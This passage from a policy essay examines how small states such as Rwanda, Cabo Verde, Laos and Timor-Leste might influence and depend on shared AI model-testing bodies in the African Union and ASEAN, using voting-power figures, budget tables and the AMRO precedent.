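However, smaller states sometimes hold positions that larger ones do not. The Africa AI Council's seven ministers come from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe, and none come from Egypt, Ethiopia or South Africa, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs Smart Africa's board. Rwanda adopted its AI policy in 2022, whereas South Africa was still developing its own in April 2026. Rwanda has since approved a national AI agency, according to Whitehead's *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (2026). The headline calls it Africa's first dedicated AI institution, although Ethiopia already had one.

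The chairperson of the AU Commission, Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, is from Djibouti, which has about 1.2 million residents. He won the post in 2025 against a former prime minister of Kenya, a much larger country.

The expectation that the largest states and the host would dominate is therefore only partly right. An active government can gain a lot of influence without a large population or economy, as Panke found in the EU. But the smallest countries, despite having equal votes, have not gained seats on the bodies that discuss AI most often. None of the seven ministers on the AI Council comes from a state with fewer than 3 million people.

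### Dependence on donors and AI companies

There is stronger evidence that a small state would depend more on outsiders than on Nigeria or Ethiopia. Four of the Africa AI Council's fifteen members come from Google, Microsoft, the French telecoms company Orange and the Gates Foundation. The foundation also gave start-up money for developing the council's strategy, according to TechAfrica News (2025). The council only makes recommendations, and companies have knowledge that ministers need. But if the council began to oversee model tests, Google and Microsoft would be helping to supervise tests of their own products.

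The AU Commission signed an agreement with Google on AI and cloud infrastructure in February 2026 (African Union, 2026). The agreement may bring African countries computing power they could not otherwise afford. But an evaluator that ran on Google's cloud would have a reason to hesitate before publishing damaging results about a Google model. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it would also have to ask companies for access, and might lose that access after a critical report.

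Donors would have a different kind of influence, because they would decide which tests the evaluator could afford, though they might not care what it concluded about a model. A donor that lost interest in small languages could end Cabo Verde's tests even if it had no objection to them. The Executive Council has already told AU bodies to write firmer agreements with partners, so that priorities do not shift halfway through a programme.

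An evaluator also needs strong security because it may hold instructions for attacking a power grid. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the AU's Chinese-built headquarters had been sending data to Shanghai every night. China and AU officials denied it, but an AI company could still cite such reports as a reason to refuse access to an unreleased model.

Other AU members could still cause problems. A host government might delay visas for testers, and a West African board member might put Nigerian languages first. But Cabo Verde could raise either problem at the AU, where, unlike at Google or the Gates Foundation, it has a vote.

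Open models can make testers less dependent on AI companies. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* discusses them as a practical way for poorer countries to take part in safety research. Testers can download such a model, run it on their own machines and publish what they find without risking their access. An African evaluator could sensibly start with open models, although the results might not apply to the closed models behind many popular chatbots.

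## What would change in ASEAN

Population is a poor guide to which members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) can check an AI model. The bloc has about 700 million residents, and at its October 2025 summit ASEAN (2025) admitted Timor-Leste as its eleventh member. Timor-Leste (1.4 million people) and Brunei (under half a million) fall below the 3 million threshold for a small state in the EU. Laos (nearly 8 million) and Cambodia (about 18 million) are larger but short of AI specialists, while Singapore, with about 6 million people, already has an institute that tests models.

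### A working institute and a planned network

| Body or text | What it does | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN's AI guides (2024 and 2025) | give voluntary advice on using AI responsibly | in use |
| Working Group on AI Governance | coordinates members' AI policies | operating |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | develops and runs model tests | operating, but national |
| Shared high-performance computer | gives researchers in all member states computing power | set up, according to ASEAN leaders in May |
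| ASEAN AI Safety Network | is meant to support training, research and shared practice | adopted in 2025, formal establishment due by the end of 2026 |

The working group leads on AI safety. ASEAN's *2025 Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) widened the group's remit to include safety, laws and standards, and ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) describes the network as a mechanism that supports the group. Neither the group nor the network has a mandate to test models for member states.

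The ASEAN AI Safety Network is running late. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general looked forward to its formal establishment by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). National leaders adopted the founding declaration that October. Malaysia was due to bring digital ministers a formal proposal in January, according to *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (US-ASEAN Business Council, 2025). The ministers endorsed the declaration, but their joint statement of 16 January (ASEAN, 2026) still referred to making the network operational. In July 2026, the secretary-general promised formal establishment "within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

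The ASEAN AI Safety Network will have its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), a statement from a Malaysian government agency, lists the network's tasks as including training, collaboration, research and the adoption of safe practices. Research could include testing models, but the statement does not commit the network to it. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the network will be voluntary and non-binding, and that leaders left ministers to settle its funding and working methods.

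The shared computer is more tangible. ASEAN's May summit statement put its power at 4.2 petaflops (ASEAN, 2026). That equals between a handful and about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, depending on the precision of the calculations. A small team could use it to test open models, but not closed ones.

### What a veto can and cannot do

The ASEAN Charter, in force since 2008, bases decisions on consultation and consensus. Consensus means no member objects strongly enough to stop a proposal. If members cannot agree, the leaders' summit may choose another way to decide, but the leaders also work by consensus.

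A single member can use ASEAN's consensus rule to block a decision. In July 2012 Cambodia, which held the chair, would not accept wording on the South China Sea that the Philippines and Vietnam wanted, and the foreign ministers ended their meeting without a joint communiqué for the first time in ASEAN's 45 years. No EU state has comparable power on the AI Board, where a simple majority is enough.

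Suppose ASEAN members discuss two proposals. The first would require every government to withdraw any chatbot that failed a regional safety test. Laos objects because it fears losing a free service that its schools use, and the proposal fails. In the second, Timor-Leste asks for $50,000 for tests in Tetum, its most widely spoken language. Timor-Leste can veto every rival project, but that would not fund its tests. To get the money, it needs all ten other members to accept its proposal.

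In 1971, the American sociologist James Coleman defined separate measures of a member's power to prevent action and its power to initiate action. The first is the share of winning groups that would lose if the member left. The second is the share of losing groups that would win if the member joined. Eleven states can form 2,048 groups, counting the empty one, and under consensus only the group of all eleven wins.

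| | ASEAN member under consensus | EU state on the AI Board |
|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent action | 100% | 15.5% |
| Power to initiate action | 0.05% | 15.5% |

These figures treat every group as equally likely, which makes ASEAN look less able to act than it is. Its digital ministers endorsed 17 projects in January 2026, and a cheap Tetum test could probably be added to such a list if someone prepared the paperwork.

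A member can also use its veto to bargain. Timor-Leste could refuse to approve a new evaluator's rules until they gave each member the right to choose one test a year. It would then get that test without having to win approval each time. But the threat is only credible if Timor-Leste could do without the evaluator, and it needs an evaluator more than Singapore does.

A veto cannot stop other members from working together outside ASEAN. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, could test models in Malay under their own agreement. The ASEAN Charter also allows some members to go ahead with economic commitments without the rest, if all members agree to this arrangement.

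### Equal dues and a small budget

The Charter also requires members to share the Secretariat's operating costs equally. The table uses an assumed annual budget of $20 million, roughly its size in the late 2010s, so each of the eleven members would pay about $1.8 million.

| | Dues per resident | Main language | Larger members with speakers of the same or a close language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | about $4 | Malay | Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia |
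| Timor-Leste | about $1.30 | Tetum | Indonesia (a minority in West Timor) |
| Laos | 23 cents | Lao | Thailand |
| Cambodia | 10 cents | Khmer | minorities in Thailand and Vietnam |
| Indonesia | under 1 cent | Indonesian | Malaysia, Singapore |

Because ASEAN's members pay equal amounts, Indonesia cannot use a larger contribution to claim a greater say. The African Union charges its largest economies more, which is easier on small states. Brunei can afford an equal share, but the same sum is a burden for Timor-Leste.

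Equal dues also keep the common budget close to what the poorest member will accept. Matching the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute would cost each state about $8 million a year, more than four times its assumed dues. Twenty testers at $150,000 each, including overheads, would cost each state about $270,000. But the equal-dues rule covers only the Secretariat's own budget, so richer members or outside partners could pay for an evaluator separately. That would help Timor-Leste's finances but give the donors influence over which tests came first.

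ASEAN's record with other shared bodies is mixed. Its leaders announced a regional centre for public health emergencies in November 2020, and in May 2026 they were still looking forward to its establishment. The regional cyber response team has made more progress. It opened in Singapore in October 2024, and all the member states at the time had joined its information-sharing system by May 2025. Singapore hosts the team and had promised about $10 million over ten years, which suggests that ASEAN can set up shared bodies much faster when there is a host willing to fund them.

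### Economists who assess the whole region

ASEAN's closest experience with shared technical assessment is in economics. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) opened in Singapore in 2011 to monitor the economies of China, Japan, South Korea and ASEAN's members. Its economists visit each member, study its finances and warn of risks. Their work supports a $240 billion arrangement through which members can borrow from each other in a crisis. Timor-Leste joined ASEAN too late to be a founding member of AMRO or the lending arrangement.

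Votes on loans depend mainly on what each state has pledged, though every state also gets the same small number of basic votes. The table uses the terms that took effect in 2014.

| | Share of pledges | Share of votes on loans |
|---|---|---|
| China, including Hong Kong | 32% | 28.4% |
| Japan | 32% | 28.4% |
| South Korea | 16% | 14.8% |
| Singapore | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Cambodia | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Brunei and Laos, each | 0.025% | 1.2% |

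The basic votes give Laos more than forty times the weight that its pledge alone would. Laos can also borrow up to five times its pledge, while Japan can borrow up to half of its own. But a loan needs two-thirds of the votes, and the ten ASEAN states in the arrangement together hold 28.4%, too few to block one.

Members' payments towards AMRO's running costs broadly follow their pledges, so China, Japan and South Korea pay most of the budget. Nationality has mattered most in the choice of director. When China and Japan both wanted the first director's post, they split the three-year term, and all directors up to 2025 came from these two countries. Brunei, Cambodia and Laos have never supplied a director. A former senior official of Singapore's central bank served for years as chief economist.

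It is hard to tell whether small members have influenced AMRO's findings, because drafts and members' comments on them are not public. Officials from these states provide figures and comment on drafts, and each member has a seat on the governing committee, which normally works by consensus. But there is no well-known case of Brunei, Cambodia or Laos openly forcing a change. AMRO has warned in published reports about Laos's heavy foreign debt, even though Laos has a seat on the committee.

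AMRO has also trained officials from poorer members and hosted them on secondment. A Laotian official who has helped assess an economy at AMRO's office in Singapore can read its next report on Laos more critically. A shared AI evaluator could offer similar training and secondments at fairly low cost.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Laos's finance ministry holds figures that AMRO needs, so it can correct an error with its own data. A government would have comparable evidence about an AI model only where the test depended on local knowledge, such as how people in Vientiane phrase a question to a chatbot.

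### A projection for Timor-Leste

ASEAN has no shared evaluator, so the following is a projection. Suppose the network in Kuala Lumpur hires twenty testers, half of them from Singapore, and the members approve its yearly test plan by consensus. The network has no power over AI companies. Suppose also that officials in Dili, Timor-Leste's capital, suspect that a popular model refuses to write bank-scam messages in English but writes them in Tetum. The answers to the five questions about influence and dependence would probably be as follows.

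Timor-Leste might be able to get the model tested in Tetum. Online scams are already a priority for ASEAN, which has a working group on them, but Timor-Leste would still have to persuade other members that Tetum matters, and only Indonesia among them has a sizeable Tetum-speaking minority. Several members would have reason to sponsor a test in Malay, and Brunei would benefit from it even without asking for one.

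Timor-Leste could shape part of the testing method, because the testers would need Tetum speakers to write convincing scam messages and judge the model's answers. The scoring system and software would probably come from Singapore, and changing them would take technical knowledge that the country may not have.

Access to results would depend, as in Africa, on the evaluator's founding rules and on any secrecy agreement with the company.

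If members had to approve each report, Timor-Leste would have a strong formal right to contest conclusions. It could block a report that wrongly cleared the model, but it would then have no report rather than a corrected one. Another government trying to attract a data centre from the same company could block a critical report just as easily. Timor-Leste would be safer if the testers published under their own names and had to answer objections in writing, even though it would lose its veto over findings.

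Timor-Leste could restrict the model at home without asking ASEAN. Members signed the region's new digital economy agreement in November 2026, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). The agreement is legally binding, but on AI it provides for cooperation rather than common supervision. In such a small market, warning people about scam messages in Tetum might do more good than a ban.

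Timor-Leste would have far more power to block a joint decision than Estonia has under the AI Act, and more freedom to act at home. But it would be much less likely to get a company to open its model to inspection or fix it.

### How much would come from Singapore

There is good evidence that smaller members would rely on Singapore for methods. ASEAN's 2024 guide closely follows Singapore's framework for AI governance. The 2025 guide on generative AI uses the same nine headings as the framework Singapore published a year earlier, including one on testing. Singapore did not impose these texts, since all the members accepted them, but members that agreed to a finished framework had less influence over it than Singapore, which wrote it.

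Singapore also leads much of the region's practical testing. Its AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, belongs to the international network of such institutes. In 2025 it helped lead a joint test in ten languages, which included Malay but not Lao, Khmer or Tetum. In late 2024 Singapore's technology regulator brought together teams from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in language models. Five of the teams came from ASEAN, but none from Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or Timor-Leste. These exercises had limited places, and nothing suggests that Singapore deliberately excluded anyone, but the choice of participants affected which problems the testers could find.

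Singapore's influence may grow in 2027, when it chairs ASEAN. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore will try to align members' approaches to AI governance, and *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that its plans include shared AI tools. In September its foreign minister also called for common global testing standards (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). If ASEAN's standards started as Singapore's, its smaller neighbours would be negotiating changes to a draft they did not write. Brunei could raise this concern early, because it hosts the digital ministers' next meeting in January 2027.

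Reliance on Singapore's staff is more speculative because it is still unclear who will work for the regional network. Malaysia, as host, may fill many of the posts. ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025) warned that the country's new AI office had to build its own expertise before it could lead the region credibly. If the office still lacks testers when the network opens, borrowing them from Singapore would be the obvious solution.

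Members can also seek help outside ASEAN. On 16 November 2026, The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) reported that Australia would promote its AI safety standards in Southeast Asia. The same day, The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that Malaysia wanted to work more closely with China on safeguards. Such competition gives Laos or Timor-Leste a choice of helpers, as Thorhallsson's shelter theory would predict. It could also leave neighbouring countries with tests whose results they cannot compare.

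Defenders of the ASEAN approach can reasonably reply that this creates little dependence, because every government is free to ignore the results of technical help that carries no binding authority. In their January statement, the ministers praised AI recommendations from which each member can pick what suits it. If a Singaporean test found a chatbot safe, Cambodia could still ban it, whereas Estonia cannot use the AI Act to ban a model the Commission has cleared.

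But being free to ignore a test does not help a state check it. If Cambodian officials doubted a result, they would have to trust it or act on a hunch unless they could get a second test. Singapore has made a second test easier to get by releasing some of its testing software as open source. Cambodia could run the same software with its own Khmer questions if it had a few people who knew how. Paying for those people would probably reduce its dependence more than another seat on a regional committee would.

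Other states and AI companies are also free to ignore results. If Timor-Leste proved that a model writes scams in Tetum, Malaysia could keep using the model and the company could leave it unchanged.
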